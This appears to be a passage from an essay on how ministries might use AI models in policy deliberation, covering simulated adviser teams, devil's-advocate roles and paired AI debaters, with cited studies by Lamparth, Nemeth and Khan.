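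One model playing a whole team of advisers is a poor substitute for a real team. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this, the simulated advisers maintained what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. Newer models may do better, but a ministry should test this before it treats such a discussion as real disagreement.

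Janis recommended **assigning someone to argue the opposite case**, but a person playing the part may be less useful than one who really disagrees. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that real dissent led groups to produce more original ideas. An AI system could argue the opposite case without the career risk a human adviser would face, but if it is the only AI in the discussion, it may win the argument because it is more persuasive than the people.

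Giving each side its own AI advocate could reduce that problem. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But each question had a right answer in the story, and the judges were not officials, so using AI advocates for cabinet decisions remains a proposal. A ministry that tries it should give both advocates the same word limit and let staff check their claims against the original documents.
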